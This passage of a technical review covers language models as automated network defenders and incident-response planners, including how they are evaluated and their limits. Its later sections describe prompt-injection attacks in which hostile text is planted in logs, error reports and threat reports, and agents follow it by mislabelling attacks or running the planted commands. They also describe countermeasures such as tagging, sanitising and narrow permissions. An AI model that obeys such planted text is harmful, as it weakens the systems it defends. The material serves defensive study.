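When the model blocked the address, the attacker got no further than one host and stole nothing. In all the other trials, the attacker infected seven hosts and took four files. GPT-4o-mini, which did badly in CAGE 4, failed mostly because it wrote an analysis but left out the structured report that the software needed. Capability therefore matters here, but part of that capability is following the output format. Every trial included an attack, so the experiment cannot show how often the models would block harmless traffic.

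In Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker and the defender were both Claude Opus 4.6. The defender could run its own commands instead of choosing from a list. The attacker had 60 minutes to collect 30 files planted as targets on a 30-host network. With no defender, it took 20 of them. One defender guarding a single host barely helped, because the attacker went through identical unguarded machines. One defender with administrator access to every host stopped the attacker completely, and so did 30 defenders, one on each host.

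However, the defenders stopped the attacker by setting firewalls on all the machines to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. In an earlier test, a defender guarding one web server applied the same rule before adding any exceptions and locked itself out. The measure counts only the files the attacker collected, so a total outage counts as a perfect defence. The Cyberwheel results could hide the same behaviour.

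A harder test on an enterprise range of about 20 hosts gave a more modest result. The defender had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start, and it reduced the number of compromised hosts by 45%. A smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times sooner, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. It lost 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as were lost with no defence.

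*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on recovery after an attack. The test network had 33 components, and a trial succeeded only if the model contained the attack, removed the attacker and restored every affected component. On the easiest of three attacks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72% of trials, Claude Opus 4.8 in 71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68%. On the hardest, the rates were 59%, 60% and 55% respectively.

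Their own system succeeded in 86% to 90% of trials, using two fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter model and a general model that writes the commands. It is also hierarchical, but it plans with a formula. It estimates how long each component takes to repair and multiplies that by the number of components not yet repaired. If one server takes 10 minutes to repair and another takes 60, repairing the quick one first gives a total delay of 2 × 10 + 1 × 60 = 80 minutes, while the opposite order gives 2 × 60 + 1 × 10 = 130. The formula gives every component the same weight, so the system would repair a printer before a far more important database that takes longer to repair.

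The system also tests its commands on a copy of the network before carrying them out. The comparison does not separate the effect of that check from the effects of fine-tuning and the planning formula. Gao and colleagues do not report how many trials each percentage is based on.

### Mixed teams and further training

Castro and colleagues also put one language model into a team with four trained defenders, where it had the largest job, defending the three headquarters zones. Of the models they tried, o3-mini lost the fewest points but took the longest, and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most points. These results compare the language models only with one another, so they do not show whether any of them did better than a fifth trained policy would have.

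KEEP mostly monitored, slept and removed malicious processes, whereas the o3-mini defender mostly placed decoys and analysed hosts, often when nothing suspicious had happened. The o3-mini defender removed processes or blocked traffic when a message from a trained teammate warned of a compromise. The messages therefore worked across the two kinds of defender, although the model sometimes misread them.

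Developers can also train a language model to choose defensive actions. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples of incidents. At each stage, the model proposes three actions, simulates three possible recoveries for each, and picks the action with the lowest expected recovery time. On recorded incidents, its plans gave recovery up to 23% faster than plans from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

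The researchers did not carry out the plans, so "faster" is a generous description. They counted one unit of time per action and added another for each action that GPT-5.2 judged unnecessary. GPT-5.2 also helped the fine-tuned model revise its guesses about the attacker, so it helped produce plans that it then assessed. Removing either the fine-tuning or the simulated recoveries made the plans clearly worse, while removing GPT-5.2's revisions made little difference.

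Reinforcement learning on security tasks has had less encouraging results. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) covers alert triage, where a model decides whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on. Closing the alert for a real attack amounts to choosing to do nothing about it. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on labelled examples, then trained it further with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

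| | Before GRPO | After GRPO, six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks closed, familiar types | 11% | 14% to 34% |
| Real attacks closed, types absent from training | 36% | 43% to 86% |

In all six runs, the model became more willing to close alerts, which hurt its performance most on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that the reward favoured closing alerts. Most of the additional errors involved one type of attack, the use of emergency administrator accounts when there was no emergency, so the size of the effect could differ for other attacks.

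The training also produced little learning signal. In one run, only 31 of 320 groups produced any, presumably because all the answers in each of the other groups earned the same reward. The model stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so its confidence could not help identify wrong ones. This result concerns triage and does not rule out that better rewards could work for other tasks. It shows that reinforcement learning can give a language model a weakness familiar from small trained policies, poor performance on attacks missing from training.

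### How long a decision takes, and what it costs

The experiments measure delay in different ways, so the table also gives what each time covers.

| Defender | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policies, Castro and colleagues | One action, including the simulator's own work | 0.01 to 0.02 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini, Castro and colleagues | One action from a fixed list | 1 to 2 seconds |
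| Three models, Barbieri and colleagues | Querying telemetry and blocking one address | 26 to 76 seconds |
| 14-billion-parameter model, Gao, Hammar and Li | One action in a five-action plan | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, Gao, Chen and Li | A full recovery plan, including checks | 29 to 90 minutes |
| Hierarchical system, Gao, Chen and Li | The same | 80 to 107 minutes |

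The figures in the first two rows are the length of an experiment divided by the number of decisions. The lower figure in each row applies if the reported time covers both episodes, and the higher if it covers only one. The four-minute figure comes from a plan that took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Doppalapudi and colleagues report no timings, but their all-language-model defender calls the model 120 times in a 100-step episode, 100 times to act and 20 times to plan.

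The CybORG and Cyberwheel simulators wait for the defender's answer before the attacker takes another turn, so a model that needs a minute per decision would score the same as one that needs a millisecond. In Barbieri's experiment, the delay matters because the attack continues while the model works, but blocking within 76 seconds was still soon enough to prevent any theft. The same response time would be too slow for an attack that finishes in a few packets, like the one in Li and Zhu's example. Recovery can tolerate longer delays, but a plan that takes more than an hour is too late to stop an intruder who is still moving.

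Published costs cover whole sessions. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiment, a single Claude Opus 4.6 defender with access to every host cost $2.81 for an hour on the 6-host network and $1.31 on the 30-host network. At one decision a minute, that would be 2 to 5 cents per decision. Thirty separate defenders cost $63 for the hour and stopped the attacker no better than the single defender. Llama-3.3-70B has no fee per use, but Doppalapudi and colleagues needed an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, to run a compressed version.

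Calling the model only when there is an alert reduces the computation needed. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts a day, ten of them real. Barbieri and colleagues measured an average of 45 seconds from first prompt to block. At that speed, one model could investigate a day's alerts in about 13 hours. Accuracy on the 1,000 false alerts is a harder problem. A model that wrongly acted on 5% of them would block 50 harmless connections a day while stopping at most ten attacks.

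## How can wrong response plans be caught before they are carried out?

Wrong responses include blocking harmless traffic because of a false alert, but a language model can also recognise a real attack and then recommend something useless or harmful. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) defines a hallucinated response action as one that does not change the expected time left until recovery.

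Suppose a hospital finds Grey Heron, the invented group from the threat report, on its FileGate server. The group got in through CVE-A, and the hospital fixed the older flaw, CVE-B, a year ago. If staff follow a model's recommendation to fix CVE-B again, they waste time while the intruders keep their access. Shutting down the appointment-booking server, which the intruders never touched, would cause an outage that staff then have to repair.

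Strictly, the 2025 definition covers only the first mistake, because the second makes recovery longer. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) widened it to any action that does not shorten the expected recovery time. Nobody can apply either definition directly during an incident, because the recovery time depends on what the attacker does next, so a planner has to estimate it.

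### Planning by simulated recovery

The 2025 planner describes progress with six yes-or-no values, which together form the recovery state:

- **Containment:** the attack can no longer spread.
- **Assessment:** the team knows its scope and severity.
- **Preservation:** the team has saved the forensic evidence.
- **Eviction:** the attacker has lost access.
- **Hardening:** the same attack would not work again.
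- **Restoration:** services and user access are back.

There are 64 possible states, and recovery ends when all six values are "yes". Each action costs one time step, so planning becomes a shortest-path problem, in which the planner looks for the route to the final state with the fewest expected steps. The outcome of an action is uncertain, so the planner estimates the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* as

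*Q̃*(*s*, *a*) = 1 + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *J̃*(*s′*)

where *p* is the language model's probability for each next state *s′*, and *J̃* is its estimate of the number of actions still needed from there. The method works as follows:

1. Before any incident, the researchers fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 examples. Each pairs incident data with the right next action or the current recovery state. Only 500 examples came from attacks on a test network, and Gemini 2.5 and o3 generated the rest from those.
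2. When an incident occurs, a program extracts identifiers such as hostnames and vulnerability numbers from the logs and retrieves current threat data about them. Without this step, a model trained on data up to 2020 might answer an attack through the 2021 Log4j flaw with only "isolate host".
3. The model proposes three candidate actions.
4. For each candidate, the same model simulates three recoveries. It predicts the state after the action, picks a next action, and continues until all six values are "yes".
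5. The program averages the lengths of the simulated recoveries and selects the candidate with the shortest average.
6. It adds that action to the plan, updates the predicted state and returns to step 3. The finished plan goes to a human operator as advice.

In the hospital, the first round might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Simulated recoveries, in actions | Average |
|---|---|---|
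| Disconnect the FileGate server | 6, 6, 7 | **6.3** |
| Fix CVE-B | 7, 7, 8 | 7.3 |
| Shut down the booking server | 7, 8, 9 | 8.0 |

The useless fix adds a step without completing a stage, so its simulated recoveries are longer and the planner disconnects the server.

Now suppose the model confuses the two flaws and wrongly identifies CVE-B as the one Grey Heron used to get in. It predicts that the fix will both contain the attack and harden the server, and its simulated recoveries take 5, 5 and 6 actions, an average of 5.3. The planner therefore recommends the fix. The simulation cannot expose the error because it is based on the same error as the proposal.

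### The bound on hallucination and its assumptions

Hammar and colleagues prove two results. The first gives a condition under which the planner always selects a useful action, provided that at least one candidate is useful:

*δ* > 2*η J*ₘₐₓ (*J̃*ₘₐₓ + 1)

Here *δ* is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action achieves. The error *η* is the largest total gap, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. *J*ₘₐₓ and *J̃*ₘₐₓ are the longest expected recovery times in reality and in the model's predictions. The proof also assumes that both are finite and that the planner simulates enough recoveries for their average to be accurate.

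The condition is demanding. If both longest recoveries are 6 actions and *δ* is 1, *η* must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. When the true outcome is certain, the model must therefore give it a probability of at least 99.4%, for every action in every state. Gao and colleagues' in-context planner, which uses the same base model and many of the same training examples, predicted the recovery state exactly in 98% of test cases. Even this average error is more than three times the limit, which applies to the worst case.

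The second result covers the possibility that every candidate is hallucinated. If the model hallucinates with probability *h*, all *N* candidates are wrong with probability *hᴺ*. Since *h* is unknown, somebody checks a sample of *L* actions by hand and measures the share *h̄* that are hallucinated. Then

P(*h* ≥ *h̄* + *ε*) ≤ exp(−2*ε*²*L*)

With 30 checked actions and 99% confidence, *ε* is about 0.28. If three of the 30 were hallucinated, *h* is at most 0.38, and the chance that three candidates are all wrong is at most 0.38³, or about 5%. With five candidates, that chance is below 1%.

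This calculation treats the candidates as independent, but they come from one model with one prompt. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases. If its errors are independent, three candidates are all wrong once in a thousand cases. If the errors instead all come from one kind of incident that the model always gets wrong, all three are wrong in 10% of cases, and adding more candidates doesn't help.

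There is evidence for the second pattern outside security. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a language model repeats each time it answers the same question. Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not fewer of these repeated errors, and all four types of detection method tested performed poorly on them. Adding evidence from a second model improved detection, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

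When Hammar and colleagues added candidates, measured hallucination fell roughly linearly, while the theoretical bound fell exponentially. They conclude that the bound's conditions did not fully hold, and point to the small number of simulated recoveries. Errors shared between candidates would produce the same pattern.

The bound also doesn't account for damage. It counts every action as one step, whether the action takes seconds or hours, and it treats an action that contains the attack but cuts off a healthy department as progress. In the state-prediction prompt that Gao and colleagues published, the model may change a stage only from incomplete to complete, so the simulated recovery cannot show a response breaking a service that was already running again.

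### Results on recorded incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms, and compared its plans with correct plans written in advance. The "recovery time" is the number of actions, counting those with unnecessary steps twice. The frontier models date from 2025.

| Incident logs | 14-billion-parameter planner | Best frontier model |
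|---|---|---|
| Malware on Windows XP (CTU-Malware-2014) | 14.2 | 14.4 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Denial of service and web attacks (CIC-IDS-2017) | 12.8 | 12.7 (o3) |
| Multi-stage attacks (AIT-IDS-V2-2022) | 14.4 | 15.5 (Gemini 2.5) |
| Software exploits on Linux (CSLE-IDS-2024) | 12.4 | 16.7 (Gemini 2.5) |
| Average | 13.5 | 16.2 (Gemini 2.5) |

The reported figure of up to 22% shorter recovery is the planner's average lead over o3, which scored 17.3. Its lead over Gemini 2.5, the best of the three models on average, is 17%. Most of that lead comes from the first and last datasets, where Gemini 2.5 scored 19.5 and 16.7. The last dataset includes the SambaCry and Shellshock exploits, which Hammar and colleagues also ran on their test network to produce training examples. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the planner on the first dataset, and all four systems performed about equally on the second.

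The results also include a "percentage" of ineffective actions, but in every row of the comparison this figure is about 5 lower than the recovery time, so it looks like a count. If it is, ineffective actions account for more than half of the recovery time even for the best method.

Removing one part at a time showed where the performance came from:

| Version | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
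|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieval | 14.7 | 4.1% |
| Without simulated recoveries | 20.9 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.7 | 12.6% |

Simulating outcomes therefore helped a great deal, even though the theory's conditions did not hold. Without fine-tuning, the small model did much worse than the frontier models.

The planner performed about as well as PPO in two simulators, CAGE 2 without its decoys and a network intrusion scenario, and it wasted fewer actions in CAGE 2. It also avoided the 10 to 20 minutes of training that PPO needed for each incident. PPO needs a simulator of the incident too, which a team under attack is unlikely to have. Hammar and colleagues still advise that a person check most actions before they are carried out.

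### Comparing forecasts with real alerts

The in-context planner from Gao and colleagues also checks its assumptions about the attacker against the network's alerts. For each of several possible attacker tactics, the model forecasts the types and priorities of alerts the tactic would cause, and the program compares the forecast with the logs. In the example settings, planning goes ahead only if at least 60% of the forecast alerts appear in the logs. After each action, the planner compares new alerts with the forecast. If they differ a lot, GPT-5.2 chooses a more likely tactic and the model plans again.

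In the hospital, a forecast based on CVE-B would include alerts about SQL injection. The logs would contain a script upload instead, so the confusion would be clear before the first action. Later comparisons are weaker safeguards because the alerts arrive only after the action has been taken.

The forecasts were fairly accurate for the four most common attack patterns, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.88, but scored only 0.57 for normal activity, because false alarms have no clear pattern to learn. Gao and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2's corrections made little difference because the test plans, typically five actions long, were too short for a wrong belief to do much harm.

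### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

The 2026 planner by Hammar and colleagues can refuse to choose. The model predicts the remaining recovery time *Tᵢ* after each of *N* candidates, and the program calculates a consistency score:

*λ* = exp( −(*β*/*N*) Σ (*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)² )

*T̄* is the average prediction, and *β* is set to 0.9. Identical predictions give a score of 1, and the planner abstains if the score is 0.9 or lower. With three candidates, predictions of 5, 5 and 6 actions give 0.82, so a difference of one action is enough to make the planner abstain.

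When the planner abstains, it gets outside feedback on the action it would have chosen, for example from an expert or a trial in a copy of the network. The feedback goes into the prompt, and the model proposes new candidates.

The score measures whether the predicted times agree, not whether the actions do. In the hospital example, predictions based on the averages of 6.3, 7.3 and 8.0 give a score of about 0.66, so the planner would abstain even though its ranking was right. If all three candidates were different ways of fixing CVE-B with the same predicted recovery time, the score would be 1 and the planner would go ahead. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a general limit of consistency checks, which fail when a model is overconfident about a false fact.

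To choose the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates in which the planner would have picked a hallucinated action, and checked each by hand. They then set the threshold high enough that a new set of this kind would get past it at most 5% of the time. This statistical guarantee holds only if new incidents resemble the 100 examples, so it doesn't cover a new type of attack. It also applies only to the share of hallucinations that get through, so more than 5% of approved actions could still be wrong.

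On the same 25 incidents, the average recovery time was 12.0, compared with 13.5 for the 2025 method. Abstention reduced the share of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. About a third of them remained, far more than 5%, perhaps because each new round of candidates gives a wrong action another chance to pass. The planner requested feedback an average of 2.24 times, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. Unnecessary requests matter little if a test machine answers them, but much more if an expert has to.

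### Trials in a copy of the network

A planner can first run its commands on a digital twin, which is a working copy of the affected machines. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, built one with five servers. Their planner rejects any candidate whose commands do not run there and scores the others by the time they took.

In tests on three attacks, with 50 runs each, the system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, while the frontier models stayed below 75%. Two earlier language-model methods, including the 2025 planner by Hammar and colleagues, recovered it in 50% to 65% of runs. On recorded logs, that planner's plans had failed only 3% of the time. The incidents differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a plan that looks right in text can clearly fail when someone runs it as commands.

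The 33-component system described in the previous section first uses its twin to replay the attack that the model has inferred, and compares the effects with what the defender observed. If they differ, the model can revise its account once. In one scenario, this raised the share of attempts that identified a particular privilege-escalation exploit from 15% to 65%. The system then tests the recovery commands in the twin in two stages, checking that they fit the machines and that they have the intended effect. If every candidate fails, the system takes no action.

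Passing these tests is still limited evidence that a plan is right. In the easiest scenario, the model identified on average only 60% of the attacker's steps even after the replay, yet Gao and colleagues counted 90% of recoveries as successful, so some of those recoveries may have left part of the intrusion untreated. Both experiments also measured success inside the twin that had approved the commands. An organisation's twin would differ from its real network, at least in recent changes and live users, and neither experiment measured how much those differences matter.

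Both systems score commands that pass testing by how long they take, so a quick command is not penalised for interrupting another service as long as recovery can continue. The tests are also slow. In the easiest scenario, planning took 80 minutes and running the chosen commands took 44 seconds.

### Hard rules that veto actions

A short program can catch some mistakes without simulation. For example, if an organisation requires approval before anyone restores a machine, the program can find every unapproved restoration in a plan. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on 200 real incidents from a financial company's security operations centre. The program checked plans against a policy with four rules: contain certain attacks, collect evidence before restoring a machine, get approval before restoring a machine, and get approval before isolating one. GPT-5.2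 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted plans from a list of five actions, with and without the policy in the prompt.

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, no policy in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

Putting a rule in the prompt is not a reliable way to enforce it, since the same policy text helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. The checking program, which works the same way whichever model wrote the plan, removed all 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations).

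Barbieri and colleagues also report that the program removed none of the steps the company's analysts had taken, and that the analysts' plans broke no rules. Both results follow largely from the test's design. The analysts' recorded plans contained no restorations, and the evidence that an isolation was approved came from a mapping of the analysts' own tasks, not from approval logs. The test does show that the program can remove forbidden actions without damaging the rest of a plan.

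A veto can stop only actions that break a written rule. The models proposed 90 address blocks that the analysts had not made, and all of them stayed in the plans because no rule covered blocking. The rules on containment and evidence never applied in these 200 incidents, so the results don't show how well they work.

Rules can also require evidence instead of forbidding an action. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), an agent that investigates alerts cannot issue its final verdict until at least two distinct sources support it. This would stop a model from acting on one misleading log entry, but two tools that read the same faulty log could still confirm the same error.

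### Human approval and its cost in time

A person can notice errors that no rule covers, such as a plan to shut down a server that the surgery department needs that afternoon. But human review takes time, and ransomware can finish encrypting files in under five minutes. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports that the slowest model analysed each five-minute window of logs in under two minutes, and that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time.

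People can also read only a limited number of alerts a day, so it helps to decide beforehand which ones they must see. In the simulated networks in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. A language model, Gemini 4, may close one of the others only if it is at least 90% confident that the alert is harmless. The policy alone sent about 80% of the detected attacks to analysts. The model missed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three networks, but it missed four in three new ones.

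People can also approve some responses in advance. Under the scheme in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an accountable person defines a set of actions that software may take immediately, and people audit them afterwards. The organisation must be able to reverse each of these actions within a time it can tolerate. Any other action needs approval first, and the software may not take it at all if it cannot wait. In the hospital, software could disconnect the FileGate server at once, since staff can reconnect it in minutes. Wiping the server would have to wait for approval, because it destroys evidence that nobody can recover.

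Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow a similar idea from the rules for self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under defined conditions. They would allow automated defence only where people can interrupt its actions, undo them and reconstruct them afterwards from records. They call for tamper-evident logs and for playbooks that reverse each response. An organisation would have to write and test those playbooks before an attack, because a failed rollback would add a second problem to fix during the incident.

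## What can attackers do to a defence that relies on a model?

A planner can mix up two vulnerabilities without anyone trying to mislead it. An attacker can also cause such errors on purpose, because much of what a defence model reads is text the attacker wrote. A web server's log records the address a visitor requested, the name the visitor's browser gave and the username in a failed login, and visitors can put almost anything in those fields. Attackers also choose the names of the files they leave behind and the wording of the emails they send, and anybody can publish a threat report.

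Attackers can easily get this text to the model, because probing a server creates log entries that the defender's software is meant to read. Text planted on a web page reaches a model only if the model happens to read that page. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), decoys increase the exposure, since an intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read what they wrote.

| What the attacker does | What goes wrong |
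|---|---|
| Plants text in telemetry | The model obeys the text or believes a false explanation in it (prompt injection), then dismisses a real attack or makes a harmful change |
| Publishes false threat reports | False facts enter the documents or graph that the defence relies on, and stay there until somebody removes them |
| Shapes an intrusion to avoid detection | The detector or policy treats it as normal activity |
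| Provokes the defence | The software isolates healthy machines or blocks real users, which does the attacker's work |

### Agents that read hostile logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a model that only gives advice. They generated logs of common attacks, planted text in every malicious entry, and asked GPT-4o-mini to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test condition had 120 malicious entries. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority made the model label 68% of the malicious entries harmless, and text that imitated the structure around the log spoiled 96% of the summaries. The spoiled summaries often left out the attack or played it down, so an analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to look further.

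Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested agents that investigated faults in a cloud service and could run commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah planted a harmful command in each of 32 logs and error reports and ran eight models five times on each. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the first dangerous command a model tried to run was exactly the planted one.

| Model | Free to fix the fault | Told to report only |
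|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B was by far the easiest model to hijack, but it was the best defender in Doppalapudi and colleagues' simulated networks, where the attacker could not write any of the model's input. It also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so part of its problem is that it does whatever a log suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran another command that Shah's program classed as dangerous in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 harmless trials, so the planted text seems to have influenced it too.

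In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on three web applications, each maintained by an agent running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker had no login and no inside knowledge, but could cause errors whose log entries contained a plausible but false diagnosis and a fix that would weaken the system. The agent adopted the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1).

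They also tried ten well-known injection phrases. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of the trials. A developer who tested only with such phrases would wrongly conclude that the agent was safe. Pandey and Bhujang found that simulated models can also give misleading results. Their program, calibrated to older published results, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in a test where the real model never obeyed one.

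### Separating data from instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the log as one sequence of tokens, so nothing in the input guarantees that it will treat the log only as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang tried three ways to help the model tell instructions from log data. The first put each log field inside labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags but not the filter, and restricted the model to a fixed set of answers.

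The table gives attack success rates in percent. The average covers all four kinds of planted text and all three tasks. The other columns give the rate for the most successful kind of text in each task.

| Countermeasure | Average | Labels, worst case | Summaries, worst case | Recommendations, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 68 | 96 | 39 |
| Tags | 17.3 | 17 | 75 | 37 |
| Tags and filter | 13.2 | 22 | 35 | 21 |
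| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8 | 33 | 38 | 20 |

The average overstates how well the countermeasures work because it includes two kinds of text that rarely succeed and that a competent attacker would not use. Fixed answers have the best average, but an attacker who picks the right text for the task still succeeds 20% to 38% of the time. Fixed answers limit what the model can write but don't change how it reads the log, which may be why they did worse than tags alone on labels. The published rates count only malicious entries, so they don't show whether any countermeasure made the model raise more false alarms.

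Filters sold for this purpose did little better. Shah ran the 32 hostile logs and reports through them. Google's filter flagged none, Microsoft's and an open-source one flagged one each, and Amazon's did not inspect this kind of input. The filters detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log, so they seem to depend heavily on context.

Pasquini and colleagues took the more drastic approach of removing the attacker's text before the agent reads it. Their tool, AIOpsShield, works as follows:

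1. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends the application many faulty requests containing a harmless marker, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where it turns up.
2. A language model drafts a template for each affected type of entry, which separates the untrusted fields from the rest. The researchers advise having a person check the templates.
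3. In operation, the tool replaces every untrusted value with a neutral label such as "user 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused forty errors. Human operators can still read the original log.

None of the attacks succeeded with the tool in place, and the researchers report that it had a negligible effect on the agents' normal work. The tool protects only the fields found in the first step, so somebody has to repeat that step when an update adds new kinds of log entry. It also assumes the attacker is an outsider. An intruder who already controls a machine may be able to forge whole entries there, including the fields the templates treat as trustworthy.

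Pasquini and colleagues argue that diagnosing a fault rarely requires text from users, but investigating an intrusion often does, because that text may contain the exploit. Ordinary detection software could inspect the original text and pass only a verdict to the model, such as "matches a known exploit", but the model would then miss whatever that software misses.

### Tracing claims to their sources

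Defenders cannot deal with false threat reports by removing untrusted text, because they want to use that text. They also cannot rely on a model to spot the falsehood, as Qian's test with invented vulnerabilities showed. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a document by its origin and by how other documents build on it. They cite earlier research in which people could not tell machine-written threat reports from genuine ones.

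Their program builds a network of documents. A newer report counts as citing an older one if a language model judges that it continues the same discussion. The program then scores each document *d* with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages:

*α*(*d*) = 0.15/*n* + 0.85 Σ *s*(*c*, *d*) *α*(*c*)

Here *n* is the number of documents, the sum runs over every document *c* that cites *d*, and *s*(*c*, *d*) is the share of *c*'s citation weight that goes to *d*. A document scores well if other high-scoring documents cite it. The program lowers the score of old documents and adds credit for the authors' earlier work. For each question, it retrieves twice as many relevant passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

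Jia and colleagues tested this on a general question-answering dataset with one to five false documents planted per question, and accuracy improved by about 10% to 15%. They also tried five questions about hacking groups, and the model answered four correctly. For the fifth, the search returned only false documents, so there was no better source to rank higher, and the model gave no answer. Five questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the highest-scoring source for two of the correct answers was Wikipedia, which anybody can edit.

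The method is weakest for new threats, because a report that nobody has cited yet scores 0.15/*n* whether it is true or false. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the author's record, so a genuine warning from an unknown researcher would rank low. Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the scoring. An attacker who did could publish several false reports that support one another.

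Tracing is also useful during an investigation. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific log fields behind any "harmless" verdict, and that it never recommend inaction unless a program can check the evidence. They did not test either rule. A full record of everything an agent reads grows large over a long investigation, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints that reveal later changes) that point to the full text. Such records help people identify which entry misled the agent, but only afterwards.

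### Narrow permissions and limits on disruption

Permissions limit the damage when a manipulation succeeds. An agent that can only read logs cannot carry out a planted command. Removing the tools is much safer than telling the model not to use them, as Llama's 30% in the report-only test shows, but it also leaves the agent unable to respond to attacks.

Shah proposes a program that sorts the agent's commands by risk. Commands that only read data run automatically, those that change something need a person's approval, and those that alter access rights or open a command shell never run. For changes, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) adds a restricted set of targets, a trial on a small part of the system, a check of the result and a way to roll back. Neither source measures how much these controls reduce successful attacks. Every approval also takes time, and the reviewer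 can be misled too. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added accurate details about the system to the attacker's false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to a reviewer.

Restricting a defence's permissions does not help if the attacker wants it to do something it is allowed to do. An automated defender has to be able to isolate machines, so an attacker may try to make it do so with false alerts. Pandey and Bhujang, Shah, and Pasquini and colleagues did not test this, so the size of the risk is unknown.

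One safeguard is to limit how many computers the software can isolate without approval. If a hospital with 300 computers sets the limit at five an hour, an attacker who triggers false alerts can disconnect only five in the first hour instead of all 300. But if real ransomware infects 20 machines in that hour, 15 of them stay connected until a person steps in. An attacker could also use up the limit with false alerts just before the real attack. The hospital could exempt its most important servers from automatic isolation, though an intruder who reached one would then have longer to work there.

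### Evidence the attacker cannot write

A defence can also check a claim against a second source. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of models that run networks and computer systems, recommends comparing different kinds of telemetry and taking independent measurements before acting. For example, if a log entry indicates that a server caused an outage, the server's performance figures should show a problem.

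Sources can agree even when the explanation they seem to support is false. Pasquini and colleagues' attackers caused hundreds of real errors, so the logs matched the error counts, and only the explanation was false. A useful second source has to provide a check on the explanation itself, for instance by showing whether the software version blamed in the log has the alleged fault.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes signs of tampered telemetry. The number of events sent may differ from the number received, or one source may account for most of the bad reports about a tool. Checking for these signs requires a record that the attacker cannot reach, and therefore extra sensors and storage. The checks also raise false alarms when records differ for innocent reasons such as a lost connection.

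Adding a second model is not enough by itself. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* advises splitting work between agents only if this creates independent evidence or checks, because agents that share context fail in the same way.

### Attackers trained against a learned defender

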